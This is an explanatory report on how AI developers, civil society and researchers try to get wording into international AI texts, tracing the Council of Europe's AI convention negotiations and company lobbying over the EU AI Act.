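# How developers, civil society and researchers get safety proposals into international AI agreements

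## How an international AI text is written and who can propose words for it

International AI agreements are texts in which governments jointly set out rules, principles or promises about how people build and use AI systems. They include a treaty adopted in 2024 by the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union. They also include UN General Assembly resolutions and the declarations that governments have issued at AI summits since 2023. Many of the ideas in these texts come from outside government. AI developers, civil society groups and researchers write safety proposals, which are suggested wording meant to reduce harm from AI systems. As non-state actors, they cannot vote for their wording or ratify a treaty that contains it.

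Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed these processes and found that states had the decisive voice in setting the agenda, negotiating the text and implementing it. Non-state actors typically took part at the consultation stage. Natorski leaves open how far companies, experts and campaigners shape what governments want.

### Kinds of text and whom they bind

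The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law. A treaty binds the states that have consented to it, but it does not normally bind companies. A state that agrees to a treaty duty on AI developers must therefore impose that duty through a new or existing law. Most international AI texts, however, are not treaties.

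| Text | Who adopts it | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | States, at a conference or through an organisation | Yes, the states that consent to it |
| UN General Assembly resolution on AI | UN member states | No |
| Recommendation of a body such as the OECD or UNESCO | The body's member states | No, though governments treat it as a political commitment |
| Summit declaration | Whichever governments endorse it | No |
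| Company commitments | The companies that sign, often at a government's invitation | Not by themselves |
| Code of practice | Varies; often experts draft it under a public authority and companies sign | Signing is usually voluntary, but a law can attach consequences to it |
| Technical standard | A standards body, often with company engineers at the table | Not until a law or contract requires it |

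The right-hand column can change after adoption. Daugirdas, in *States as Gatekeepers in Global Governance*, gives the example of the International Accounting Standards Board, which professional associations from ten countries set up. By 2010, more than a hundred countries had adopted its reporting standards. Critics then objected that a private body with only commercial members was in effect making law, and the board was placed under a state-controlled monitoring body. So a developer or research group may write a voluntary standard that later becomes a legal duty, though only if a government makes it one.

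Some texts are also written by one group for another to follow. In 2023 the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, issued a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Governments wrote the code, companies are supposed to follow it, and each jurisdiction may apply it in its own way.

### From an NGO's paper to a treaty article

Treaties go through the longest procedure, and the other texts mostly use a shortened version of it. For example, suppose an NGO publishes a paper and wants a Council of Europe treaty to include this sentence from it: "Developers shall report every serious AI incident to a public authority within 72 hours, and the authority shall publish the report."

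Someone has to authorise an international text before drafting begins. *Treaty-making in the Council of Europe*, a 1999 book by Polakiewicz, an official in the organisation's treaty office, lists the bodies that can start a treaty. They include the Parliamentary Assembly, which is made up of members of national parliaments and had by then prompted more treaties than any other body. The Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, must then approve the project and give a drafting committee terms of reference that set its task, membership and lifetime. An NGO has no formal right to start a treaty, but it can lobby a parliamentarian or a ministry, and it should ask for terms of reference broad enough to cover its proposal. If they cover only governments' own use of AI, for example, the committee can't add a reporting duty for developers.

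Preparatory work comes next, and it is often the most open stage. For the AI convention, an expert committee spent 2019 to 2021 studying whether a treaty was feasible and what it might contain, according to Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)*. A civil society account on the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) describes observers who attended all of that committee's meetings, made suggestions, and worked with national delegations and the secretariat. At the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, the experts who drafted the input for its 2019 AI recommendation included people from industry, trade unions and academia. Government bodies then reworked and adopted the text. Our NGO does well at this stage because the convention committee's final report lists "incident reporting" among the possible elements of a treaty. The report is a list of topics, so it does not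 include the 72 hours.

The zero draft is the first full text that negotiators receive. The chair of the AI convention's negotiating committee prepared the revised zero draft with help from the secretariat, the organisation's permanent staff. Getting a proposal into this draft is valuable because someone must then object to have it removed, whereas a government must introduce any proposal that was left out. In the invented example, the chair writes: "Each Party shall ensure that developers report serious AI incidents to a competent authority without undue delay." The sentence now addresses states, as a treaty must, but it no longer includes the deadline or the duty to publish.

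Then governments negotiate. The AI convention went through three readings between early 2023 and March 2024, with a new working text after each of the first two. Delegations propose amendments, and they commonly put square brackets around words they have not agreed. Much of this happens in a drafting group, a smaller body that may exclude observers, as states decided in Strasbourg in January 2023 according to ICC's *Third Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a report by the International Chamber of Commerce. The NGO finds a sponsor, a government willing to put the 72 hours and the publication duty forward as its own amendment. A second government objects that reports could expose systems its intelligence services use. They settle on this:

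> Each Party shall, as appropriate, adopt measures so that developers report serious AI incidents to a competent authority without undue delay. This article does not apply to activities that protect national security.

The second sentence is a carve-out, a clause that exempts some actors or uses from the obligation. "As appropriate" is probably the bigger concession, since it lets each state judge how much to do. In this invented example, the 72-hour deadline now appears only in the explanatory report, as an example of a reasonable period. The committee that drafts a Council of Europe treaty normally writes such a report alongside it. Polakiewicz notes that the report can contain elements that are absent from the treaty. The report is not binding, but it can help lawyers interpret the treaty.

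Adoption formally fixes the wording. The Parliamentary Assembly usually gives an opinion first, and in April 2024 it proposed several amendments to the AI convention. The Committee of Ministers adopted the convention a month later. Polakiewicz considers major changes at this level unlikely, except on political questions where the experts are deadlocked, so an NGO that wants major changes has a better chance if it gets involved earlier.

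A treaty does not bind states as soon as it is adopted. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012), signing usually signals that a state intends to join and obliges it not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. The state takes on the full obligations only once it has ratified the treaty and the treaty has entered into force. To ratify, it deposits a formal instrument, typically after its parliament has approved the treaty. A state may also attach a reservation to exclude or change how a provision applies to it, unless the treaty forbids this or the reservation would defeat the treaty's purpose. The incident article could therefore be adopted and still not apply in an important country. NGOs and companies can lobby national parliaments over both ratification and reservations.

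The time a treaty takes to enter into force varies widely. After the deaths at the Heysel football stadium in May 1985, European governments drafted and adopted a convention on spectator violence and brought it into force by November. The UN agreement on biodiversity in the high seas was adopted in June 2023 and entered into force on 17 January 2026, according to a United Nations notice.

Follow-up work can reopen questions that the negotiators closed. After the AI convention was adopted, the Council of Europe's committee worked on a non-binding method for assessing AI systems' effects on human rights, and civil society representatives took part, according to its *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* page. In the example, the NGO would ask again for its 72-hour deadline in similar guidance. The deadline would not be binding, but governments that objected to a legal deadline may accept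 a suggested one.

### Consensus and majority

Under a consensus rule, states adopt a text only if no participating state objects, so each has a veto. A state usually doesn't need to block the whole text, because the others will give up a sentence to save the rest. Drafters who expect an objection to a sentence may leave it out from the start. A state that merely dislikes the wording can let it through by staying silent.

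Under a majority rule, a lone objector can't block a text. The United Nations convention on treaties requires by default the consent of all the states that drew up the text, but at an international conference two thirds of the states present and voting can adopt it, unless the same majority chooses another rule. The Council of Europe's ministers need two thirds of the votes cast and a majority of all members. If all 46 members vote, 31 can adopt a treaty and 16 can block it.

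Until 1993, a two-thirds majority could adopt a text at the organisation, but a single objection could stop the ministers from opening it for signature. Polakiewicz recounts that a draft convention on underwater cultural heritage reached the ministers in 1985 but went no further because of a dispute over its geographical reach and what it might imply for Greek and Turkish claims in the Aegean. In 1993 the ministers extended the two-thirds rule to opening for signature.

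In practice the gap is narrower than the rules suggest. Formal votes in Council of Europe drafting committees are rare, because outvoted states can stay out of the treaty, and a text forced through by a majority is likely to collect fewer ratifications. This matters for frontier models, the general-purpose AI systems at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. A treaty on them without the United States or China would have little power over the developers based there. Natorski reports, from an interview with one anonymous government representative, that the chair of the OECD talks steered towards a text the United States could accept. That is a single source, but the incentive is clear. Even the UN General Assembly, which can decide by majority, adopted the American and Chinese resolutions on AI in 2024 without a vote.

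Summit declarations follow a looser practice. More than 60 governments endorsed the Paris summit's statement in February 2025, and it was published even though the United States and the United Kingdom refused to endorse it. The host still wants such important governments to endorse the text, so the bargaining over wording happens beforehand.

### The routes in

Getting a government to sponsor a proposal is the most direct route, and late in a negotiation it is often the only one. Under the 1976 rules that Polakiewicz describes, an observer's proposal could go to a vote only if a committee member sponsored it. Sponsorship also gives the government control over the proposal. It can trade the NGO's deadline for something it wants more in another article, and the NGO may not be in the room to object.

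A non-state actor can also sit on a national delegation. Under the Vienna rules, a state must authorise the people who act for it, but those people need not work for the government. Daugirdas lists representing member states as one of the roles that private actors now play in international organisations. A delegate from a company or university can attend closed meetings but must follow the government's instructions.

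Observers attend under their own name. In general they may speak or submit comments but not vote, and each forum decides whom to admit and to which meetings. Under its rules, the Council of Europe does not cover observers' expenses, which presumably favours organisations that can afford regular trips to Strasbourg. Its AI committee's observers included Human Rights Watch, the digital-rights group Access Now and the International Chamber of Commerce, while internet companies took part through a separate partnership with the organisation. Daugirdas cites an estimate that 56 percent of international organisations offered private actors some form of access in 1990 and more than 90 percent did two decades later. States can withdraw this access, and Daugirdas stresses that authoritarian governments and many developing countries distrust it, the latter partly because well-funded Northern groups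 can end up being heard more than small states. Her examples are good evidence that governments control access, but weaker evidence of whose wording gets used once observers are admitted, which is harder to measure.

The chair and the secretariat have the most influence over the text around the zero draft and whenever negotiators ask for compromise wording. Observers can send them proposed wording without first finding a sponsor. Joining an expert group is better because members help write the draft itself, but governments or the organisation usually choose the members and can rewrite what they produce. For UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, experts wrote the preliminary draft, and governments then negotiated the text among themselves.

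Public consultation is open to far more people but gives each of them less say in the text. For the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement, officials held eight thematic sessions, including one on AI, with companies, experts and other non-state participants. Governments negotiated separately, and Natorski describes the non-state participants' role in the drafts as limited to updates and exchanges of views.

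Companies can sign promises about their own conduct, a route that NGOs mostly lack. At the Seoul summit in 2024, a group of technology companies adopted a voluntary pledge alongside the governments' declarations. A company that signs directly doesn't need to find a sponsor and has a large say over the wording, but its pledge creates no duties for states.

The last route is through national politics. A company can lobby its trade ministry, and an NGO can brief members of parliament or start a press campaign, so that the delegation arrives with their position already in its instructions. This works even where a forum admits no outsiders, and it is hard to trace. Natorski found that only states had initiated the General Assembly's AI resolutions and that other actors' roles in them were usually undisclosed.

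## The Council of Europe's AI convention

In May 2024 the Council of Europe adopted a framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It was the first binding international agreement on AI. States that join promise to apply their existing human-rights commitments to AI, but the treaty creates no new rights. They also promise to assess the risks of AI systems and to give people whom a system significantly affects a way to challenge its decisions.

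Governments negotiated the decisive parts in private. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, reconstructed the talks from interviews and documents for the Global Public Policy Institute, a Berlin think tank. Readers can check some of the interviewees' claims because the convention's first draft and many of the comments on it are now public.

### From an open committee to a closed drafting group

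CAHAI, the Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence, began the preparatory work in September 2019. Only member states could take decisions, but companies, academics and civil society groups could join its working groups. In its feasibility study of December 2020, the committee recommended a new binding treaty rather than a non-binding text or an update of older treaties. More than 200 participants joined a consultation the following spring. The binding option had broad support, but participants disagreed about whether the treaty should regulate companies directly. A minority, many of them from business and technical bodies, worried that rigid rules would stifle innovation, and some respondents thought voluntary self-regulation could replace binding rules.

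In January 2022 a second committee, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), took over with a mandate to write the treaty. At its first plenary in April it asked its chair, the Swiss official Thomas Schneider, for a draft. It also promised "an inclusive and transparent approach to the negotiations", according to the Council of Europe's record of the meeting. Schneider's text, the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), is dated 30 June 2022. On the same day the member governments instructed the committee to proceed quickly, as the Council of the European Union later noted. Companies, civil society groups and universities were still represented when the committee discussed the draft in September, as ICC (2022) recorded.

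The EU then slowed the talks because it was still negotiating its own AI Act, and the European Commission did not want a treaty that might conflict with the Act. Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, citing the news site Euractiv, reports that the Commission wrote to EU governments in August 2022 telling them not to engage further in the talks. Eight civil society organisations objected after the September plenary, according to CADE's *Civil society organisations urge EU not to delay*. The member states gave the Commission its negotiating mandate in November, and Hoxtell dates the start of serious negotiations to spring 2023.

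By then non-state actors had lost their place in the drafting. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society observers call for an effective Council of Europe Convention*, they could attend the plenaries, but only potential future signatories could join the drafting group. The United States was also an observer without a vote, but its officials were in the drafting group because it could sign the treaty.

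Officials told Hoxtell that limiting the group to states would let it work faster and delegations speak more candidly. They also said that leaks of national positions had complicated the talks. Closing the group didn't end the leaks. Statewatch, a civil liberties organisation, published the restricted zero draft and the comments on it about a week after Euractiv reported the closure.

It is harder to say who wanted the closure. According to Statewatch, Euractiv reported that the United States had asked for a closed group so that countries' positions would not become public. By this account, states took no formal decision, but the secretariat recorded the proposal in the minutes as if they had agreed to it. Anonymous sources told Euractiv that Washington had put pressure on the secretariat, which wanted an American signature on the treaty. The International Chamber of Commerce, however, recorded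 a decision by states in January 2023, so they may have later confirmed what the secretariat had already minuted. CAIDP, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a Washington research and advocacy group that was also an observer, blames non-member states in general. Hoxtell lists both the Commission and the United States as having accepted the limits. The American request is plausible, but the detailed account comes from one news report with unnamed sources. The United States also had no vote and could not have closed the group alone, so the 46 member states share responsibility for allowing it.

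Eleven civil society organisations objected in a joint statement, Digitale Gesellschaft's *Negotiations of Council of Europe [Framework] Convention on AI* (2023), that the closure broke the committee's terms of reference, which required it to strengthen the "meaningful participation of civil society in its work". They added that states had also shut out participants from other Council of Europe bodies. Verfassungsblog's *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* (2023), by three CAIDP authors, argued that the Council of Europe had wrongly followed the precedent of its 2001 cybercrime convention, a treaty about police cooperation drafted behind closed doors, instead of the update of its data protection convention, which civil society had helped to shape. The article also complained that many delegates now came from the economic ministries that handled the AI Act rather than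 from the human-rights side of government.

The closure also caused practical problems. The drafting group's documents were confidential, so observers could not share them with their own members for comment. Global Partners Digital, an official observer, noted that its *First thoughts on the revised zero draft* (2023) relied solely on public documents. The committee circulated drafts for comment, but Hoxtell reports that observers had little time to reply and often repeated their written comments in plenary to make sure that delegates acknowledged them. New organisations could not easily join, because every member state had to agree to admit them. A total of 68 representatives of civil society, academia and industry formally took part.

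### The dispute over private companies

The zero draft covered companies. Article 4 committed states to apply the treaty to AI systems "regardless of whether these activities are undertaken by public or private actors", and Article 6 added further duties for public bodies and their contractors. Statewatch mistakenly described the draft as applying only to the public sector.

Some governments disliked this scope from the beginning. In September 2022, Japan called it unclear and too broad, according to the Council of Europe's *Compilation of Comments on the Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Switzerland asked for a distinction between public and private responsibilities. According to Statewatch, the United Kingdom did not ask for the private sector to be covered, though several other delegations did. ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI,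 supported the scope. Microsoft supported it in part, welcoming the aim of narrowing the gap between rules for the public and private sectors.

States then argued over two models for applying the treaty to private companies. Under an opt-out model, a state that joined would have to apply the treaty to companies, such as an employer that uses AI to rank job applicants, unless it declared an exemption. Under an opt-in model, the treaty would cover companies only if the state chose to include them. A government could leave companies uncovered under either model, but with an opt-out it would have to announce that it was exempting them from a human-rights treaty.

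The United States insisted on the opt-in model. According to Hoxtell's interviewees, it made clear from the start that it could accept binding rules only on public uses of AI, including uses by companies working for public agencies. Congress had not passed a general AI law, and the Biden administration's executive order on AI mostly applied to federal agencies. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom supported the American position. The Commission wanted an opt-out, which matched the AI Act's coverage of both public and private actors. It argued that leaving companies out would undermine the treaty.

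CAIDP wrote to Antony Blinken, then US Secretary of State, asking him to oppose an exemption for companies. Three groups that represent technology firms, the Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA), the Chamber of Progress and the Developers Alliance, sent a competing letter urging him not to support binding requirements on the private sector. They said that handing regulatory authority to an unelected European body could damage American leadership in AI, according to SIIA's news notice *Tech Industry Coalition Urges Blinken to Resist Private Sector Carveouts*, whose headline states the opposite of the industry's position.

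The associations got most of what they wanted. Political scientists call this preference attainment, and it doesn't prove influence. The associations' letter probably didn't cause the result, since the American position predated it and rested on limits in domestic law. The letter may have made a late concession less attractive to the State Department, but there is no direct evidence of that.

Civil society groups campaigned on the same issue until the end. When states began to discuss ways to limit the treaty to public authorities, ARTICLE 19's *Open Letter to Council of Europe AI Convention Negotiators* called for it to cover the public and private sectors equally. ECNL, a legal organisation that represented the Conference of INGOs in the talks, counted 130 signatories, including academics, investors and NGOs. Müller repeated the demand on behalf of AlgorithmWatch in *The Council of Europe’s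 Convention on AI*, before the final round opened on 11 March 2024. The campaigners argued that most risks to human rights come from how private companies design and use AI.

The Commission supported them, but it had less at stake because companies in the EU would have to follow the AI Act regardless of the treaty. Many EU governments, including Germany, France and Spain, also thought that attracting more signatories mattered more than an ambitious text. In the end, the Commission gave up the opt-out and obtained a requirement that each state explain its choice.

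Article 3 of the final treaty therefore has two provisions on scope. One applies the treaty to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. The other requires states to address the risks that arise from all other private actors, in a way that fits the treaty's purpose, and to declare how they will do so. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* reproduces three such declarations:

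- Norway will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private actors.
- Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures".
- The EU will apply the principles and obligations through the AI Act.

Once Norway ratifies the treaty, the treaty's obligations would thus apply to the employer that ranks applicants there, while Ukraine could handle the employer differently. If the employer were ranking applicants for a government ministry, the treaty would cover it in either country.

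Hoxtell calls this outcome the opt-in model. The label is slightly misleading, because a state that ratifies can't ignore companies. But "other appropriate measures" is vague enough that a government could probably cite laws it already has. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan have all signed, but none of them appears in the list of declarations.

### The exemption for national security

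The Commission and the United States disagreed again over national security, but this time the United States wanted the broader treaty. The zero draft exempted only AI systems used for national defence. For national security, Article 8 allowed a state to restrict certain rights of people affected by AI, such as the right to know that a system had informed a decision about them, if the restriction was necessary and proportionate in a democratic society. The treaty would therefore have covered an intelligence agency's use of AI for surveillance, with some room for secrecy.

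In its comments, Japan asked what "national defence" meant, given that national security is broader. It also doubted that anyone could distinguish defence systems from others at the design stage, since most AI systems have both civilian and military uses. ALLAI accepted the defence exemption as a limit of the Council of Europe's mandate but wanted states to pledge to prevent the spread of autonomous weapons and an AI arms race. Hoxtell does not list that pledge among civil society's gains.

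American officials argued that the treaty should cover national security uses. They reasoned that any government could eventually ask to join, and that one that did not respect human rights, such as China's, would find joining harder if the treaty applied to its security services. They also thought that democracies should not exempt themselves from the norms they were setting.

The Commission could not agree to this. Its 2021 proposal for the AI Act had excluded military uses without mentioning national security, but EU governments, which insisted that security and intelligence remain outside EU law, widened the exemption. They then gave the Commission no mandate to include national security in the treaty. The United States accepted that the EU would not change its position, and Article 3 exempts national security activities.

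Civil society groups had opposed both exemptions. They sided with the Commission on companies and with the United States on national security, and lost both times. In each dispute, the winning side's negotiators had no authority at home to agree to more. The Biden administration could not promise to regulate companies without Congress, and the Commission could not exceed its mandate. Observers in Strasbourg had little chance of changing either constraint. The better time to argue about national security was probably 2022, when EU governments were settling the AI Act's exemption and the Commission's instructions.

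### What civil society gained

Hoxtell credits civil society organisations with three gains: the requirement in Article 16 to assess AI systems' effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law; a reference to human-rights law in the national security exemption; and passages in the Explanatory Report. Government officials confirmed in interviews that the groups' arguments had affected negotiating positions and some of the wording. These interviews are better evidence than the groups' own claims, but they do not show how the gains compare with the text that existed before the drafting group closed.

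Article 11 of the Council of Europe's zero draft already required states to adopt a method for assessing the risks and impacts of AI systems. The article applied to both public and private actors, and the method was to follow a model in an appendix to the treaty. Türkiye's comments identified that model as HUDERIA, a framework from CAHAI's time that the Council of Europe developed with the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute. The idea therefore seems to have come more from researchers than from campaigners in the later negotiation.

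Campaigners may have helped to keep the requirement for impact assessments. In September 2022 Japan called the first paragraph of Article 11 too ambitious, and Sweden asked whether anyone had analysed the administrative burden. But civil society was not alone in defending impact assessments. Microsoft also endorsed them and suggested in detail what developers and deployers should each include. The surviving version is also narrower, since Article 16 does not automatically cover private companies that are not working for public bodies, and HUDERIA has become a voluntary tool.

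The wording on human-rights law softens a defeat, the exemption for national security. Article 3 expresses an understanding that exempt national security activities are "conducted in a manner consistent with applicable international law", including human-rights law, and with respect for democratic institutions. The zero draft did not need such a clause because it had no general exemption for national security. The necessity and proportionality test in Article 8 of that draft would have given a person affected by a security agency's system more to rely on. Hoxtell cites one interview for civil society's role in this clause.

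Article 5 of the zero draft required states to ensure that AI research and development respected sustainability and the need to protect the environment. The final treaty's list of fundamental principles has no environmental principle. Civil society instead obtained language on the importance of environmental impact assessments in the non-binding Explanatory Report, which the European Court of Human Rights could still consult when interpreting the treaty.

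Digitale Gesellschaft and ten other groups issued a joint statement in July 2023. The table compares six of their requests with the zero draft and the adopted treaty.

| Request in July 2023 | Zero draft, June 2022 | Treaty, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Cover public and private actors | Covered both | Covers public bodies and their contractors; states choose how to address other companies |
| No exemption for defence or national security | Exempted national defence | Exempts national security |
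| Mandatory impact assessments for public-sector and high-risk systems | Required a method for assessing systems in both sectors | Requires assessments, within the treaty's narrower scope |
| Public register of these systems, with assessment results | None | None |
| Criteria for banning unacceptable systems | Three banned practices, and a power to ban or suspend other systems | No listed bans; authorities can impose bans or moratoria |
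| Independent oversight with enough resources | Independent national authorities with enough resources | National supervisory bodies; much depends on how each state sets them up |

Article 14 of the chair's zero draft would have banned public authorities from using biometrics to identify people or infer their emotions. It would also have banned social scoring that decides access to essential services. Japan doubted that these bans were feasible, and Sweden asked why the draft singled out these practices. By July 2023, the civil society groups were asking for each state to provide for bans where it considered them appropriate, which was less than the chair had proposed a year earlier.

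A smaller dispute was over research and development. Civil society groups wanted binding duties at every stage of an AI system's life, and some asked for mandatory impact assessments at the design stage. Officials preferred to focus on how systems are used, and resisted prescriptive rules on research because they feared harming innovation. The dispute matters for frontier models because some of the dangers that worry safety researchers arise during training and testing, before anyone uses the model. The Council of Europe's draft for the final reading still had square brackets around a preamble phrase on the design, development, use and decommissioning of AI. The compromise covers a system's whole life and acknowledges the risks of its early stages, but leaves states to decide what to do about them.

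An early change to the preamble, by contrast, gave human rights more weight. The zero draft referred to a "proper balance" between human rights and economic, security and other interests. Sweden asked whether human rights should not come first in a treaty of this kind. In the revised zero draft, the Council of Europe changed the phrase to the "need to ensure respect for human rights", with the other interests only to be taken into account. Civil society groups may have asked for the same thing, but Sweden's written comment is the clearest evidence of where the change came from.

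### Why companies said little

Private-sector participants included Meta, Microsoft, IBM, the Spanish telecoms company Telefónica and the International Chamber of Commerce. They spoke less than civil society did, and Hoxtell found that their presence at plenaries fell considerably after July 2023. The working draft that followed the first reading came out that month. According to the Council of Europe's *Convention on AI and human rights (draft July 2023)* (2023), it combined the chair's own proposals with provisions that states had provisionally agreed on, so companies could see which way the text was going.

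Companies had little reason to object. The treaty would consist of broad principles for governments to interpret and would place no direct duties on companies. American firms expected no new regulation from it, and firms in the EU would have to comply with the AI Act anyway. Companies mainly asked for a narrow definition of AI in line with the OECD's, consistency with existing frameworks, and responsibilities that varied with a company's role. Most state negotiators already held similar views.

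In its September 2022 submission, Microsoft asked that developers handle the risks of design and testing, and that organisations deploying a system handle the risks of using it in a particular setting. It proposed replacing "all necessary" measures against serious risks with reasonable, effective and appropriate ones. It also warned that one duty on public bodies could cover ordinary email and spreadsheet software. Not all of its requests would have weakened the treaty. Microsoft wanted public bodies to publish summaries of impact assessments for high-risk systems, which is close to what civil society requested the next year, and it proposed strict legal limits on police use of facial recognition.

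Companies could also work through governments. In July 2023, Müller's *Battle in Strasbourg* urged negotiators to resist corporate lobbying, and the industry associations' letter to Blinken shows that some of that lobbying took place in Washington. An American company had more to gain from lobbying its own government, which had a seat in the drafting group, than from speaking in a plenary. So we can infer from the empty seats in Strasbourg that companies were fairly comfortable with the text, but not how much they had influenced it.

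### Signatures and ratifications

The convention opened for signature on 5 September 2024. By autumn 2026 it had 21 signatories, the latest being Albania, which signed on 15 June (Council of Europe, 2026). The EU signed on behalf of its 27 members. The other signatories are fifteen Council of Europe members outside the EU, including the United Kingdom, and five non-member countries: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay.

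Only the EU had ratified the convention. The European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (Sud.ua, *Європа вводить обов’язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту*), and the EU completed ratification on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026).

The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three from Council of Europe members. The zero draft required six, including four from members. The EU's ratification does not count towards the three because the EU is not a member, so at least three of the four ratifications still needed must come from member states. Council of Europe treaties normally take effect about three months after the last ratification they need, so this one will not be in force before 2027.

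Governments have several reasons to delay ratification. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian news article, draws on an analysis by the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law". It has the form of a binding treaty but so far works mainly as a signal of support. Signing gives a government some reputation for backing human rights in AI, while ratifying may require a legal review and new domestic rules. Once in force, the treaty would also set up a Conference of the Parties, a regular meeting of the states that have joined, which would interpret the treaty and monitor how they apply it.

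Hoxtell considers American ratification highly unlikely under the Trump administration. If so, the opt-in compromise secured a signature from the United States but not a binding commitment. Other governments also wanted flexibility, so the text might have been much the same without American pressure, though the Commission would have had one less reason to concede.

The delay affects civil society too. The Conference does not exist yet, and under the treaty the states that join will write its rules of procedure. The first few to ratify will therefore largely decide whether NGOs can attend and what governments must disclose. According to the Council of Europe, the negotiating committee ended in 2025 and a steering committee on new and emerging digital technologies succeeded it. Hoxtell expected existing observers to keep their status, but it was still unclear how much they could do. Companies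 have a separate channel, and in 2026 Microsoft signed a framework agreement with the Council of Europe (2026) on cooperation over AI and human rights.

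## The European Union's AI Act and code of practice for general-purpose models

The AI Act is a European Union law, not a treaty, but 27 governments had to agree on it with the European Parliament. The talks are unusually well documented because journalists and campaigners have obtained many of the companies' lobbying papers through freedom of information requests. We can therefore compare the wording a company proposed with the law's text.

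The Act covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, in a few short articles. The European Commission, the EU's executive, had independent experts fill in the details in a code of practice. Companies could therefore try to shape the same duties twice, first through governments and then through the experts.

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. Its draft banned a few uses of AI, set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones such as selecting job applicants, and left most others alone. The member states' governments, meeting in the Council, agreed their position in December 2022, and the Parliament adopted its own on 14 June 2023. Negotiators from the three institutions then worked out a common text in closed meetings called trilogues. Companies could not take part, so they needed a government or a member of the Parliament to propose their wording.

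### OpenAI's requests in 2022

Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022, five months before the company released ChatGPT. According to the Commission's record, the employees worried that the Act would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk. In the Time article *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, Perrigo (2023) quotes a Commission source who complained that OpenAI had not explained what good regulation would look like.

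In September OpenAI sent officials a seven-page white paper, this time proposing specific wording. It objected mainly to Article 4c of a draft that France had circulated while holding the Council's rotating presidency. The article exempted a provider from the high-risk rules if its instructions excluded high-risk uses, unless the provider had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". OpenAI argued that this exception would discourage companies from looking for misuse. It wanted to exempt any provider that excluded high-risk uses, periodically assessed the possibility of misuse and took reasonable measures against it.

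The objection was fair, since a company that tested its models carefully could have lost an exemption that a careless company kept. But OpenAI said it already took such precautions, so its replacement would also have kept its own models out of the strictest category.

| OpenAI's request, September 2022 | The adopted Act |
|---|---|
| Exempt providers that exclude high-risk uses and manage misuse | Contains neither version of Article 4c; sets separate duties for general-purpose models |
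| Do not class a system as high-risk because its text could pass for a person's; rely on labelling | Requires providers to mark AI-generated output in a machine-readable way |
| Do not require a new assessment after safety updates | Has no general exemption for safety updates, but allows for changes planned in the original assessment |
| Limit high-risk uses in hiring and education to those with a material impact on people's opportunities | Exempts some systems that do not materially influence decisions |
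| Let the Commission remove uses from the high-risk list | Lets it do so under certain conditions; the Czech presidency had already proposed this |

Perrigo showed the paper to two civil society experts after the Parliament had adopted its position, when the trilogues had barely begun. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights said of the human-like text provision, "They got what they asked for." Daniel Leufer of Access Now thought a new exemption for systems that only assist human decisions closely matched what OpenAI wanted. OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its views and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

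One change in the final text fits OpenAI's complaint especially well. The original list of high-risk uses included AI for "advertising vacancies", which OpenAI feared would cover a customer's tool for drafting job descriptions. The adopted list refers instead to placing "targeted job advertisements". OpenAI got the result it wanted, but this doesn't show that it caused the change.

Microsoft and Google had also argued that the strictest duties should fall on whoever applies a model to a risky purpose. Uber objected to classing all AI used in employment as high-risk, according to *Byte by byte* (2023), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. More than a hundred civil society organisations called the exemption for less consequential systems a dangerous loophole, because companies would decide for themselves whether the rules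 applied to them. The Parliament's legal service also criticised the exemption, but the negotiators kept it.

### The dispute over foundation models

After ChatGPT's release, the Parliament's two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed in March 2023 to treat systems that produce complex text without human oversight as high-risk. Members of the Parliament registered 67 meetings on AI that month, the most in the period Corporate Europe Observatory studied. The Parliament then chose a milder approach and created a separate category of "foundation models", whose providers would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Providers of generative models would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

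The category of foundation models came from a Stanford University paper, which defined them as models that are trained on broad data, generally with "self-supervision at scale", and can be adapted to many tasks. In self-supervision, a model learns by predicting parts of its data, so humans do not need to label the data first. The Parliament largely followed this definition. OpenAI told Perrigo that it had supported the new category. The final Act uses the term "general-purpose AI models" instead, but its definition still contains the phrase "self-supervision at scale".

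Companies then turned to the Commission and the governments. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023, up to that autumn, of which 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics or research institutes. These counts measure access and provide little evidence of what anyone achieved with it. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) found that business groups were more inclined than other groups to favour lax rules in a 2020 consultation.

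The papers that the Swedish government released are more informative. Meta sent member states a 134-page table in the format that the trilogue negotiators used, with columns for the positions of the Commission, the Parliament and the Council. Meta replaced the negotiators' column for the agreed text with one titled "Meta's suggestion". A sympathetic official could have copied a cell straight into a government's amendment, and few NGOs could afford to prepare something similar.

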